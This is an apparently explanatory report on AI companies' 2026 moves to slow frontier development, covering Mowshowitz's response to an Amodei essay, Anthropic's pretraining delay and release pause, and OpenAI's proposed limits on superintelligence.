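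Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that companies should stay liable for the harm they cause and that federal law should set a minimum. He accepts that a leading company can get its rivals to adopt higher safety standards, as Anthropic's strategy intends, but objects that it also draws them into a race to superintelligence. He thinks the higher standards don't justify the race, because he considers even the ones Anthropic is aiming for "woefully inadequate".

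The companies had taken only modest steps. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale research continued in the meantime, which would make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 others were to follow. A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

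The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that neither company stopped releasing frontier models during the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and only then paused further general releases until it could better detect misuse. The companies had no binding agreement on a shared limit, and the waiting period of 60 to 90 days was still a proposal. Amodei has promised to extend the training delay if Anthropic's security work is not good enough by January, when a new Democratic-controlled Congress will also take office.
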